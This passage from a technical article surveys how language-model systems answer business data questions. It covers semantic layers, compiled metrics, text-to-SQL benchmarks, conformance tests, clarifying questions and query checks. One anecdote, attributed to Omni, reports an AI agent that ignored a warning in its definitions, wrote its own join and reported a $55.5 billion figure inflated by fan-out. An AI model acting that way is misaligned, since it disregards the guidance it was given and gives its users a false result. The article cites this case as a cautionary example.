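description: Orders placed in a month, including any refunded later
table: orders
grain: order_id
filter: customer IS DISTINCT FROM 'test account'
date_column: placed_at
time_zone: UTC
formula: COUNT(*)
```

### How a definition becomes SQL

When someone asks on 10 March how many sales the shop made last month, the model doesn't have to write a query. It chooses a metric and a month:

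```yaml
metric: monthly_sales
month: 2026-02
```

A program called a compiler combines this request with the definition and writes the SQL:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM orders
WHERE customer IS DISTINCT FROM 'test account'
  AND placed_at >= '2026-02-01'
  AND placed_at <  '2026-03-01';
```

The query returns 3, for orders 102, 103 and 104. `IS DISTINCT FROM` keeps guest orders that have no customer name, which `<>` would drop. The person who writes the definition only has to get this right once.

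A compiler can also prevent fan-out. Suppose someone asks for the number of sales in February and the number of order lines. A query that joins the two tables and counts rows would return 6 for both. Lightdash, whose reporting software can read dbt's definitions, explains that dbt's compiler, MetricFlow, aggregates each metric in its own subquery and only then joins the results. This correctly gives 3 sales and 6 order lines.

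### Giving the model definitions as text

A simpler option is to put the definitions in the prompt and let the model write the SQL, but nothing then forces the model to follow them. Omni, which sells an analytics product with a semantic layer, describes an AI agent that read a set of definitions and commented, "I have all the definitions I need". The agent then ignored a warning in them and wrote its own join. Fan-out from that join inflated the result, and the agent reported that one marketing campaign had generated $55.5 billion in potential sales.

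The retail study by Rumiantsau and Fokeev measured how much text definitions help. Each of three frontier models from early 2026 answered 100 questions twice, once with only the schema and once with a short document as well. The document listed formulas, default tables and peculiarities of the data. Rumiantsau and Fokeev give its size as about 4 KB, although its 8,969 characters would take up roughly twice that. They scored 99 of the questions, because one reference query was too heavy to run:

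| Model | Schema only | With the document | Answers that became right | Answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

Many of the gains came from rules that a model could not have inferred. For example, the database had one table for online sales and another for all sales, and the document stated which one "sales" meant by default. Without the document, models added up daily stock counts across many days, which made inventory figures about a thousand times too high.

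Even with the document, each model got 31 or 32 of the 99 questions wrong. Some of these questions asked for calculations that the document didn't define, such as percentiles and correlations. Others needed long queries in which a small difference changed the layout of the result, and a few were ambiguous. An AI judge graded the answers, so some answers marked wrong may have been acceptable. Rumiantsau and Fokeev expect a longer document to fix most of the rest, but they didn't test one.

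The questions were also harder than most people's everyday requests, since a fifth were rated "expert", and each model had only one attempt and could not look at the data. But the analyst who wrote the document knew the dataset well. According to the study, a document written without knowledge of the benchmark might have helped less.

Cube, the software company behind the study, benefits from a finding that definitions matter more than the choice of model. However, the test used a text document, not Cube's compiler. Cube's *Why semantic layers make LLM analytics reliable* describes the document as an afternoon's work for an analyst. That estimate doesn't include the time an organisation might need to agree on what its metrics mean.

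Pillai's experiment also suggests that written definitions can prevent some errors completely. It tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 100 questions about invented car dealer data. Given only the schema, the model left out required filters on 78% of questions and used the wrong grain on 15%. Both rates fell to zero when the prompt included the definitions.

Accuracy with the text definitions was still only 50%, compared with 95% for Pillai's full system, which checks each query against the definitions and sends faulty ones back to the model. Most of the improvement probably came from information that the text version lacked, including which dealers each user was allowed to see, rather than from the checking, since only 9 of the 82 questions that called for a query needed a second attempt.

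### Letting the model choose only among compiled metrics

*Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (Ganz and Perigaud, 2026) compares ordinary text-to-SQL with a compiled layer. Ganz and Perigaud both work for dbt Labs, which makes the layer they tested. They ran each of 11 questions about an insurance company's data 20 times.

Three of the questions needed joins between tables that the layer couldn't make. Ganz and Perigaud then had a language model design three additional tables that combined some of the original ones, and they repeated the test with these tables available to both methods:

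| Test | SQL, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | SQL, GPT-5.3 Codex | Layer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Layer, GPT-5.3 Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tables, 8 questions the layer covered | 62.5% | 51.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Original tables, 3 questions it didn't cover | 70.0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Original tables, all 11 questions | 64.5% | 64.5% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| With three more tables, all 11 questions | 90.0% | 84.1% | 98.2% | 100% |

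The semantic layer was much more accurate on the questions it covered. But the additional tables raised text-to-SQL's accuracy too, by about 20 to 25 percentage points, which is more than the remaining gap between the two methods. So much of the benefit came from better-organised data, which doesn't require a semantic layer. The language model also designed the new tables specifically to answer these 11 questions, which a company can't do for questions nobody has asked yet.

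Two other vendors have reported results that make the advantage less clear. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) describes a system from the software company Bodo that answered the same questions correctly in all 220 runs, using the original tables. The model wrote in PyDough, Bodo's own query language, which a compiler turns into SQL. The system inferred the links between tables and the meaning of columns from the schema and the data, rather than having people write the definitions.

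This approach can reveal how tables fit together, but not a policy that the data doesn't contain. The shop's table would look the same whether or not its accountant counted refunded orders as sales. Eleven questions are also too few to distinguish between several systems that all score close to 100%.

MotherDuck, a database company with its own tool for giving agents written context, found that text worked better than definitions in Malloy, a language that compiles to SQL. On about 400 questions, agents scored 100% when their prompts included examples of SQL. When they had to use the Malloy definitions, the best run scored 95%. The agents needed extra turns to write Malloy, which they had probably seen far less often in training than SQL.

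### Whether a compiled layer can return a wrong number

Ganz and Perigaud write that dbt's layer "never silently returns wrong data", because it gives an error message when it can't answer a question. Elsewhere in the article, they write that the query is correct provided the model "picks the right metric and dimensions". A dimension is a category used to filter or divide a metric, such as month or country.

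Without that condition, the claim is too strong. Suppose the shop's layer has one metric for the number of sales and another for revenue. If someone asks "How much did we sell last month?", meaning revenue, the model might choose the number of sales and answer 3. It might also choose the right metric but the wrong month. Both requests are valid, so the compiler would write a working query and return a plausible number without an error.

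The test results don't establish how often this happens. When Ganz and Perigaud compared more models on the original tables, Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 87.2% to 87.5% on the questions the layer covered. Each setting had five runs, according to dbt Labs' *Comparing models and thinking effort*, so 87.5% means 35 correct answers out of 40. The scores barely changed with the amount of reasoning, which is consistent with Opus getting the same question wrong every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also got 4 of its 220 answers wrong in the later test with more tables.

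Ganz and Perigaud don't say whether these misses were error messages or wrong numbers. If they were all error messages, they would be consistent with the claim, but even one wrong number without a warning would disprove it.

A separate experiment does distinguish refusals from wrong numbers. Ai (2026), in *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, used a larger set of questions from the same insurance benchmark. The model could choose only from metrics, attributes and routes between tables that a program had found for the question, and a compiler wrote the SQL. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 38 questions three times with each method:

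| Outcome | Model writes SQL | Model chooses, compiler writes SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 78 | 113 |
| Wrong number | 29 | 0 |
| Right on this data, but probably by coincidence | 7 | 0 |
| Refused | 0 | 1 |

This is good evidence that a compiled system can avoid most silent errors on questions it was built to handle. But Ai developed the compiler while looking at the benchmark's questions, and removed six of the original 44 after seeing the systems' answers. On all 44, the compiled system got 38 right every time, compared with 22 for direct SQL. The compiled system also had business definitions that the other method lacked, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the compiler. Ai acknowledges that the model can still choose a valid option that isn't what the user meant.

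### Coverage and upkeep

A compiled layer can answer only the questions its definitions cover. If the shop has defined monthly sales but not repeat customers, a question about repeat customers should produce a refusal, even though the `orders` table has the data. Text-to-SQL can still attempt an answer, and in the dbt test it was right 70% to 100% of the time on the three questions the layer couldn't handle.

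Ganz and Perigaud recommend using the layer for important figures and text-to-SQL for exploration. Ai also expects companies to combine the two. But a system that switches to text-to-SQL whenever the layer can't answer brings back the risk of silent errors. The user needs to know which method produced the number, because a figure from an agreed definition can look identical in a chat message to one from a query the model has just written.

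Definitions take work to write. Ai's insurance example needed 26 declared relationships between concepts, each with a note on whether following it could repeat rows. These notes can also be wrong. For example, someone might declare that every order has only one order line. A single order with two lines disproves this, but until someone checks the data, the compiler may leave out the step that prevents fan-out.

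Definitions also go out of date. Suppose the shop's developers create a second test account named "demo". The definition of monthly sales excludes only "test account", so the layer would start counting demo orders as sales. Every report would show the same wrong total, so comparing reports would not reveal the error.

The work is easiest to justify for metrics that many people use repeatedly and that would cause harm if they were wrong. For simple questions about a database that few people use, Ai suggests giving the model definitions as text and letting it write the SQL.

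### Testing existing queries against a definition

Changing a definition in the semantic layer doesn't change the queries people have already saved in reports, spreadsheets and scripts, so some of them may still follow the old rule. Zhu and colleagues, whose rules for refunds and late records were described earlier, developed a way to test saved queries.

The obvious check is to run the saved query and compare its result with the value that the new definition gives on the current data. Let q be the query, C the definition, a the request (such as revenue for January) and D₀ the current database. The check passes if:

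Exec(q, D₀) = Metric(C, a, D₀)

Exec is the result of running the query, and Metric is the correct value under the definition. As with execution accuracy, the two can match by coincidence. A query conforms to the definition only if they match on every valid database:

Exec(q, D) = Metric(C, a, D) for every valid database D

A database is valid if it satisfies the business's rules as well as the schema's. For example, a refund can't be larger than the payment it returns.

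Suppose the shop used to subtract refunds in the month it paid them, but now subtracts them from the month of the sale. A saved query for January still follows the old rule:

| Data | Saved query | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Current data: one January order worth 40, with no refund | 40 | 40 |
| Test data: the same order, with 10 refunded in February | 40 | 30 |

The saved query's answer is correct today, but it would become wrong if Ana got a partial refund. The second row is a counterexample, so the query doesn't conform.

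### The changed-definitions experiment

In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested this method on 32 invented pairs of old and new definitions. In 26 pairs, the new version changed the metric's meaning, for example by treating tax differently or using a different exchange rate. The other six changed only the documentation or an unrelated metric.

Two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 12B, wrote one query for each old definition and one for each new definition. The researchers compared each old query with both the old and new definitions, and each new query with the new definition, which produced 192 query–definition pairs.

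Each query was run on 381 small databases of sales, payments and refunds, called ledgers, to test whether it conformed to the definition. A separate program calculated the correct value for each ledger. In 144 of the 192 pairs of query and definition, the query's result differed from the correct value on at least one ledger. In 36 pairs it matched on every ledger, and the other 12 were unresolved, for example because a query failed to run.

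Of the 144 pairs in which the query did not conform to the definition, 63 still agreed on the current data, so checking only today's number would have missed 44% of them. Changed definitions were only part of the problem. Old queries failed against new definitions in 56 of 64 pairs, but 88 of the other 128 pairs also failed, even though the model had just read the definition when it wrote the query.

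In an earlier pilot with the same models, the most common mistake was to add up sales and refunds separately and then subtract the refunds from the sales. If there were no refunds, their total was `NULL`, so the subtraction also gave `NULL`, which the query then replaced with 0. For the shop, such a query would report January's revenue as 0 instead of 40.

Running a query on hundreds of ledgers may be impractical, so the researchers also tested whether eight would be enough. One method took them in a generic order. The other chose ledgers that would reveal different kinds of mistake, such as one with a refund in a later month and another with a sale recorded late. Both sets included the current data:

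| Test | Nonconforming pairs detected, out of 144 | Agreeing pairs rejected, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Current data only | 81 | 0 |
| Eight ledgers in generic order | 127 | 0 |
| Eight chosen ledgers | 137 | 0 |

Choosing the ledgers carefully raised detection by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 13.6). Most of the benefit came from testing on more than the current data, since even the generic set found 46 more nonconforming pairs. The method worked just as well when it chose ledgers using only the new definition's rules, without prioritizing what had changed.

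The zeros in the last column are to be expected, because the test rejects a query only when it finds a ledger where the results differ, and the 36 agreeing pairs had already matched on all the ledgers. Only a mistake in one of the test's programs could have caused a rejection. Some of those queries might still fail on a ledger that nobody tried.

The rejections are more useful because each comes with an example that a person can check. By contrast, when the researchers asked gpt-oss-20b to judge the pilot queries, it wrongly rejected 29 of the 33 that agreed with their definitions. With a revised prompt, it wrongly rejected only one, but it caught just 68 of 104 nonconforming pairs, while tests using eight chosen ledgers caught 101.

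The failure rates don't measure how often saved queries fail in real companies, because the researchers invented the definitions, tables and test data, and both models were small enough to run locally. Each query also had to return a single amount of money, so the experiment didn't cover tables of results or breakdowns by customer.

Conformance testing also needs a definition precise enough for a program to calculate the correct value. If a semantic layer already has a definition that covers the question, Zhu and colleagues recommend running it directly instead of asking a model to write a new query. Their test assumes that the definition is correct and that the business has approved it. If the shop's definition mistakenly included test orders, the test would pass queries that counted them and fail queries that correctly left them out.

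## When a system should ask the user what they mean

A metric definition can record what the shop counts as a sale, but it can't show which metric or period a particular person has in mind. And many questions have no agreed definition. If the shop's question about last month's sales leaves the period and the treatment of refunds open, the system can respond in four ways:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
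| Ask | "Should I include orders you have since refunded?" |
| State an assumption | "You made 4 sales in February, including one you have since refunded." |
| Show several answers | "You made 4 sales in February, or 3 without the refunded order." |
| Guess | "You made 4 sales." |

A system that guesses what the user means can answer quickly and is often right, but when it guesses wrong, nothing alerts the user. Stating the assumption adds only a few words, but it helps only if the user reads it and knows enough to object. Showing several answers makes the choice visible without interrupting the user, although five yes-or-no choices could produce 32 answers. Asking the user can settle what they mean before they see a number, but it delays every answer, including those the system would have guessed correctly.

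The right choice depends partly on what an error would cost. Let p be the chance that a guess is wrong, L the cost of using the wrong number and c the cost of answering a question. If the user's reply can be trusted, asking is worthwhile when:

p × L > c

If a wrong figure in a tax return would take two hours to correct, a 5% chance of error loses the user six minutes on average, far more than the ten seconds it takes to answer a clarifying question. If the user is only curious, the system probably only needs to state its assumption.

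### Finding and ranking the questions

A system can't ask about a choice it hasn't noticed, so it first has to find the possible readings. *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* describes one method:

1. A language model writes several candidate queries and gives each a probability.
2. A program compares the queries piece by piece. Each difference, such as two versions of a date filter, becomes a choice that the user could settle.
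3. The program calculates how much uncertainty each choice would remove and asks about the one that would remove the most.
4. It discards the queries that conflict with the reply, rescales the other probabilities and repeats the process until one query is likely enough or no differences remain.

The method measures uncertainty as entropy. If Y is the query the user wants, its entropy in bits is:

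H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

This is 0 when one query is certain and 2 when four are equally likely. The expected information gain from settling a choice X is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the reply:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − Σₓ P(x) H(Y | X = x)

The paper's example is "List employees who joined after 2020 in sales." The model writes four queries with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 1.922 bits. Only one of the queries, with a probability of 0.2, includes the marketing department as well as sales. If the system asks about this, there is an 80% chance that three queries remain, with an entropy of 1.5 bits, and a 20% chance that one remains, with an entropy of 0:

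1.922 − (0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0) = 0.722

The four queries also differ in whether they return every column or only each employee's ID and name. The probabilities for that choice are 0.6 and 0.4, so asking about it would gain 0.971 bits of information. The formula therefore ranks a question about columns above one about departments, although the choice of columns doesn't change which employees are listed.

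One way to avoid this is to calculate the gain for the answer instead of the query. The shop's question has two choices, which produce four readings. All of them count the test order, to keep the example small:

| Period | Refunded orders | Orders included | Count | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar February | in | 102, 103, 104, 105 | 4 | 150 |
| Calendar February | out | 102, 104, 105 | 3 | 100 |
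| Past 30 days | in | 103, 104, 105, 106 | 4 | 110 |
| Past 30 days | out | 104, 105, 106 | 3 | 60 |

Both periods give a count of 4 with refunded orders and 3 without. Only the refund question matters for the count today. The revenue is different in every row, so someone who wants that figure needs to settle both choices. If the four readings are equally likely, the gains in bits are:

| Question to the user | Gain about the query | Gain about the count | Gain about revenue |
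|---|---|---|---|
| Which period? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Include refunded orders? | 1 | 1 | 1 |

How much the system learns by asking also depends on how likely each meaning is. If the user were four times as likely to mean calendar February as the past 30 days, asking which period they meant would provide only 0.72 bits of information about the query, because a guess would usually be right.

This ranking improved results modestly in testing. On 290 Spider questions for which the model had less than 70% confidence in its best query, choosing clarifying questions by expected information gain led to the right result 76.6% of the time. A version that ignored how likely each option was led to the right result 73.4% of the time, or on nine fewer questions.

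### Readings that agree only on today's data

Merging two readings of a question because they return the same number can hide a real difference between them, as *AskWise* shows (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026). Some systems do this because asking the user to choose seems pointless when the number is the same.

In one example, a user asks for total revenue. The database has three completed orders worth $60, $10 and $30, and a pending order with no recorded amount. `SUM` skips the missing value, so the total is $100 whether or not pending orders count. If someone then fills in the missing amount as $50, the total becomes $150 with pending orders and stays at $100 without them. A system that had merged the two readings when their totals matched could no longer detect that it needed to ask the user whether to include pending orders.

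AskWise considers cases that each combine a possible correction to the data with a possible meaning of the question. It asks about a choice only after finding two cases that differ in that choice alone and give different answers. In the example, it could hold the missing amount at $50 and compare the totals with and without the pending order. It stops asking once all remaining cases give the same answer. If the user wants only completed orders, the total is $100 regardless of the missing amount, so nobody has to look that amount up.

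Liang and colleagues tested how often agreement between two readings of a question depends on the current data. They took pairs of queries, one for each reading, from AmbiQT, a benchmark of ambiguous questions. They then swapped two values in one column and ran both queries again. Of the 1,206 pairs that had agreed before the swap, 424 (35%) gave different results afterwards. The swaps were artificial and the test covered only one kind of ambiguity, so this isn't an estimate of how often readings diverge in a real company.

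Asking about everything would avoid wrong merges but waste the user's time. Liang and colleagues compared several approaches on 120 generated sales tasks, each with one choice about meaning and three about duplicate records. A system that chose one interpretation and returned its result was wrong in 580 of 1,920 trials, or 30%. A system that always asked all four questions was never wrong, but 79% of its questions could not have changed the answer. Another system, AskWise, was also never wrong and averaged fewer than one question per trial. However, it had to run about 13 queries, which could be slow on a large database.

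For the shop, skipping the question about the period is reasonable if someone wants a count right now. But the two counts match only by coincidence, and an extra order on 6 February would make them differ. The period also matters if the user next asks how much those sales were worth. So a system that doesn't ask should still state which period it used, especially if the user might save the query.

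### How much asking helps

*BIRD-INTERACT* tests whether models can ask for the information they lack. Twelve expert annotators made clear database tasks ambiguous by using vague phrases such as "elderly people", leaving out details such as the number of decimal places, and removing definitions from the documentation. The full set has 600 tasks with an average of 3.9 ambiguities each.

A language model simulates the user. In one mode, the tested model follows a set conversation and can ask one question per ambiguity, plus three more by default. In the other, it works as an agent and decides when to ask, read the documentation or run a query, within a budget. A model that solves the first part of a task then gets a follow-up request.

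GPT-5 completed both parts of only 8.67% of tasks in the conversation mode and 17.00% as an agent. It completed the first part of 14.5% and 29.2%, respectively. An experiment tested whether its SQL or its questions were to blame by giving it the clarifying conversations that Qwen3-Coder and o3-mini had held with the simulated user. GPT-5's success rate rose with either model's conversations, so poor questions had been part of the problem.

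In *Beyond Correctness*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, which played both the agent and the user. They kept only the tasks that the agent could solve when given every clarification in advance, which left 171 of the 300 tasks in the smaller BIRD-Interact set. These 171 tasks had an average of 3.6 ambiguities each that only the user could resolve.

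Without interaction, the model got 22.8% of these tasks right. When it could explore the database and ask questions freely, it got 74.3% right, but on average it asked about only 2.6 of the 3.6 ambiguities. When it was told to ask a particular number of questions, its accuracy rose from 64.9% with two questions to 88.9% with ten. But many of the extra questions were poor. With ten questions, an average of 2.9 per task were about unimportant details, and the user could not answer another 1.8.

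Planning the questions in advance made them more relevant, but the agent didn't always follow its plan. It planned 4.1 questions on average and asked 3.3. After a few replies or some database results, it was often confident enough to write the query without asking the rest.

To prevent this, Li and colleagues built PlanPool, which keeps the planned questions in a list outside the conversation. The agent can add questions to the list, and it can't submit a query until it has asked or deliberately dropped every one. In one task, the user wanted to know which museum objects needed "urgent care". The user's first reply settled which score to use, so the agent dropped a question about a different score. A later reply revealed that the database didn't store the right score, so the agent added a question about how to calculate it.

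The study divides results by whether they were right and whether the agent had asked about every annotated ambiguity:

| Outcome on the 171 tasks | No plan | Plan in the prompt | PlanPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, asked about every ambiguity | 33.9% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| Right, missed at least one | 40.4% | 37.4% | 32.2% |
| Wrong, missed at least one | 17.0% | 10.5% | 8.2% |
| Wrong, asked about every ambiguity | 8.7% | 10.0% | 10.5% |
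| Average number of questions | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

Li and colleagues use the term "ungrounded success" for cases where a system gives the right answer but misses an ambiguity. The shop's 30-day count, which happens to match February's, would be an ungrounded success if the system never asked which period the user meant. An ungrounded success isn't always luck, because the system may have chosen a sensible default.

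In the study, a "silent failure" is a wrong answer on a task where the agent missed an ambiguity. Silent failures fell from 10.5% of tasks with a plan in the prompt to 8.2% with PlanPool, a difference of only about four tasks. Wrong answers of all kinds fell less, from 20.5% to 18.7%. On a larger set of 225 tasks, silent failures fell from 11.1% to 8.4%, but accuracy also fell, from 69.8% to 67.1%. PlanPool clearly made the agent ask about more of the ambiguities, but the evidence that it reduces wrong answers overall is weak.

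The filter also makes all these accuracy figures higher than they would be on ordinary questions, because it removed the 129 of 300 tasks that the agent failed even with every clarification.

### Asking a question the user can answer

A vague clarifying question can waste the user's time without preventing an error. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a user who asked for a company's operating loss carryforward, a past loss that can reduce future tax. The table had figures for 2018 and 2019. One model asked for "more context", the user repeated the name of the item, and the model gave the wrong figure, 131,028. Another model asked which period the user meant, was told the end of 2019, and gave the right figure, 73,260.

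*ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, lists three common failures: asking generic questions, silently making an assumption, and inventing a condition instead of asking, such as stating that the data is sorted. Treating a stated assumption as a failure makes sense for code that runs unattended, but it seems too strict for a sales figure if the assumption appears beside the number and the user can easily change it.

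Multiple-choice questions are easier to answer. Ding and colleagues built a system that finds ambiguous phrases and lists options for each. In one example, the question is how many racing drivers born after the end of the Vietnam War have been "ranked 2". The system offers two dates for the end of the war, one in 1973 and one in 1975, and shows the columns that could hold the ranking. Users can type a different answer or skip a question that isn't relevant. The system then checks the clarified question for new ambiguities. The paper is a demonstration and gives no accuracy figures.

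*ARCS* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also uses multiple choice, with sliders for vague thresholds such as "high". One of its examples is a question about each nation's total revenue in 1995. Revenue could be before or after discounts and could include or exclude returned items. The nation could be the customer's or the supplier's, and the year could apply to any of four dates. Listing every combination would take 32 options, while asking about each choice separately takes only ten in total.

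The researchers compared ways of asking, using o4-mini, a 2025 model, and a simulated user. They estimated the user's effort from how much text the simulated user read and wrote:

| Way of asking | Right results | Estimated effort |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with no limit on questions | 43.7% | 34 |
| Conversation with one question | 31.5% | 20 |
| List of complete readings | 28.9% | 39 |
| Multiple choice for each ambiguity | 42.4% | 18 |

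Multiple-choice questions were almost as accurate as an unlimited conversation and took about half the effort. The system can also show the result of each choice immediately, so the user can see whether it changes the number.

Hu and colleagues also accept results with extra columns, so a model can get full marks by returning both gross and net revenue without asking which one the user meant. This works well for two clearly labelled totals. With 32 possible totals, the user would have to make the same choices as if the model had asked, but from a much larger table.

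### Ambiguities the model never notices

None of these methods helps if the model doesn't notice the ambiguity. If every candidate query uses calendar February, the calculated information gain from asking about the period is zero, however unclear it is which period the user meant.

On 311 tasks from ARCS, models differed more in how well they found ambiguities than in how well they wrote SQL:

| Result | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.5 |
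|---|---|---|---|
| Found every annotated ambiguity and reading | 59.2% | 40.8% | 22.5% |
| Found exactly those and no others | 0% | 9.3% | 8.0% |
| Right result after asking its own questions | 57.9% | 51.8% | 38.6% |
| Right result when given the intended reading | 67.5% | 74.6% | 67.9% |

GPT-6 Sol wrote better SQL than GPT-5 when it had the intended reading, but it got fewer tasks right overall because it missed more ambiguities. GPT-5's lists of ambiguities always had omissions or extras, so its users would face more unnecessary choices. The benchmark leaves out phrases such as "last year", so it doesn't test whether models notice that "last month" is ambiguous.

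People miss ambiguities too. Hu and colleagues annotated the questions themselves, spending about 2.5 hours on each. On a second pass, they found errors in more than 60% of them, including ambiguities and interpretations they had missed.

In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) distinguish the ambiguity in a question from the part of it that a particular model can recognise and answer. For example, "Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*?" has different answers for the 1967 and 2016 films, but a model with information about only one film has no reason to ask which is meant. They suggest that a model should decline to answer if it has no valid answer, answer if it has one, and ask the user what they mean if it has several.

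To find out which answers a model has, the method asks it to list possible answers and write a clarified question for each one. The method keeps an answer only if the model reliably gives the same answer to the clarified question. A test on 96 ambiguous database requests from AMBROSIA counted only readings that the model could answer correctly once someone had spelled them out. With GPT-5.5, the method found exactly the right set of answers for only 12 requests, and asking the model once for a list did about as well. A model can therefore miss a reading even when it could have written the right query for it. Under the suggested rule, it would then answer without asking, and the user would have no sign that another reading existed.

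Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognised an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but answered without asking for clarification when asked the question itself. More context can make a model more confident without clarifying what the user meant. In Su and Cardie's study, retrieved background material made models even less likely to ask. Li and colleagues found that a database agent given the full schema and documentation at the start asked fewer questions than one that had to look things up, and was less accurate (69.6% compared with 74.3%).

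### What real users can answer

Most of this evidence comes from simulated users, who reply truthfully, know what they want and never lose patience. In the museum task, the simulated user supplied an exact formula that combined four properties of each object. A real curator might not know that formula. *Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, says that its simulated replies test whether the missing information is enough when someone provides it perfectly, and do not estimate performance in real use.

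BIRD-Interact compared its user simulator with human experts, who played the user for seven models on 100 tasks. The models' success rates with the experts correlated at 0.84 with their success rates with the simulator. This suggests that models would rank in much the same order with either, although seven models are too few for a precise estimate. The comparison doesn't show how someone unfamiliar with the data would reply.

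*If Only My CGM Could Speak* (2026) tests an assistant for people with diabetes who use a continuous glucose monitor. The test used 63 ambiguous questions from real users, simulated replies to the assistant's clarifying questions, and data from four people. One round of clarification raised the accuracy of the reported values by an average of 4.3 percentage points. For one of the four people, the clarification seemed to narrow some questions too far, and the assistant left out some necessary analyses.

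Studies with real people are small. Hu and colleagues asked eight people who regularly analyse data to try both conversation and multiple choice, with three questions for each. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated conversation higher than multiple choice for effort (3.50 versus 2.63 on average) and frustration (2.88 versus 2.00). Their confidence in the result was about the same (5.25 versus 5.38). The study didn't report whether people got the right answers. In *PleaSQLarify* (2026), participants used a visual tool to correct how a system had interpreted their questions. They completed 84.4% of the tasks, but a few said the tool took time to learn, and three left early because of time.

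These studies provide little evidence about the downsides of interrupting users with a question. Participants have agreed to spend time on the task, while someone who wants a quick figure before a meeting may pick the first option without reading it. A careless reply can do more harm than a guess by the system, because the system will treat the reply as confirmation.

Some users can't answer a clarifying question. A new employee at the shop, for example, may not know whether the accountant counts refunded orders. The system could then show both figures with the rule for each, or refer the question to whoever is responsible for the metric. Hu and colleagues treat a few recurring choices, such as how to handle ties, as settings that the model receives with every question. If the shop does the same with its refund rule, the system won't need to ask later users about refunds.

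## Automatic checks on a query and what they can catch

A system can check its query before it shows a number, even if it doesn't ask the user anything. A grounding check tests whether a query is supported by the question, the schema, the data or an agreed definition. A verifier uses such checks to accept or reject a query without seeing a reference query. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong queries it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct queries it rejects.

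Checks differ mainly in what they compare the query with:

| Compared with | What goes in | What comes out | Wrong queries that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and schema | query, table and column names | an error message, or none | any that use valid names |
| Stored values | the query's filters, the data | filters that match nothing | filters that match the wrong rows |
| Shape of the result | the query's result | a warning about empty or odd results | any with a plausible result |
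| The question | question, query | a verdict or a score | those that break a rule the question leaves out |
| Other generated queries | results of several queries | the most common result | mistakes that most of the queries share |
| Small invented databases | question, schema, query | a match or mismatch with an expected answer | mistakes that the invented rows don't expose |

### Grammar, schema and stored values

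The database makes the simplest check itself when it parses a query and looks up each name. *SafeQL* (Lee and Kim, 2026) uses the database's parser and name lookup to repair queries. If a query refers to a column that doesn't exist, it replaces only the faulty part and tries again. Compared with systems that rewrite the whole query, this raised accuracy by up to 5.8% and used as little as a fifteenth of the tokens.

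A repair can also turn a query that fails with an error message into one that runs but returns a wrong answer. When several replacements would run, SafeQL picks the one closest in meaning to the original query. Suppose the shop's model filters on a column named `order_date`, but the table has `placed_at` and `shipped_at` instead. The query would run with either column, but the wrong one would count some orders in the wrong month.

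SQLens, the system by Gong and colleagues, applies stricter rules. It has 14 error signals, nine from the database and five from a language model. One signal flags joins between columns that the schema doesn't link, such as the client and account numbers in the bank example. Another flags tables that a query doesn't need, so it would flag the shop's fan-out query, which joins `order_lines` without using anything from it. But many unneeded joins are harmless. Among the BIRD queries that this signal flagged, only 62% of those written by the text-to-SQL system MAC-SQL were wrong, and 55% of those by CHESS. The signal would also miss a query that repeats orders but does need the order lines.

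To check stored values, SQLens runs each filter by itself and reports any that match no rows. This catches `gender = 'Female'` in a table that uses the letter F. In Tian and Zhang's PV-SQL, the model can run up to five small queries to see what the columns contain before it writes the final query. Without this step, GPT-4o's accuracy on BIRD fell from 65.1% to 62.1%. At the shop, looking at the `status` column would show that some orders were refunded, but not whether the staff count them as sales.

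### Why an empty result is only a clue

Many systems treat an empty result as a failure. Lee and Kim do the same, although they note that a query that returns nothing may be correct. *ReToolSQL* (2026) and *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) choose among several generated queries and ignore those with empty results.

On benchmarks, the convention works well. Gong and colleagues tested two related signals on queries from three systems:

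| Signal and measure | DIN-SQL | MAC-SQL | CHESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter matches nothing: flagged queries that were wrong | 96% | 76% | 81% |
| A filter matches nothing: wrong queries flagged | 47% | 8% | 11% |
| Empty result, or a column of only zeros or missing values: flagged queries that were wrong | 99.7% | 100% | 98% |
| Empty result, or a column of only zeros or missing values: wrong queries flagged | 37% | 7% | 13% |

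The third row probably overstates how reliable the signal would be in a company, because benchmark questions tend to have answers. In a company, a zero can be correct, for example when a shop sold no umbrellas in February. A bigger problem is that the signal missed about nine in ten of the errors made by the two more accurate systems (last row).

Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, found an even weaker signal on 800 BIRD questions. Checking whether a query ran and returned rows distinguished right queries from wrong ones no better than chance. One possible reason for the difference is that a count with no matching records still returns a row containing 0, which SQLens flags but a check for returned rows does not.

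A system that treats an empty result as proof of error can replace a right answer with a wrong one. When a query returns nothing, the system by Wang and colleagues prompts the model to loosen the query's filters, for instance by using `LIKE` to search for part of a name. This helps if the query misspelled a value. But suppose a shop sold 12 pencils and no pens in February. A search for product names containing "pen", which also matches "pencil", would change the correct answer of 0 to 12.

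### Comparing the query with the question

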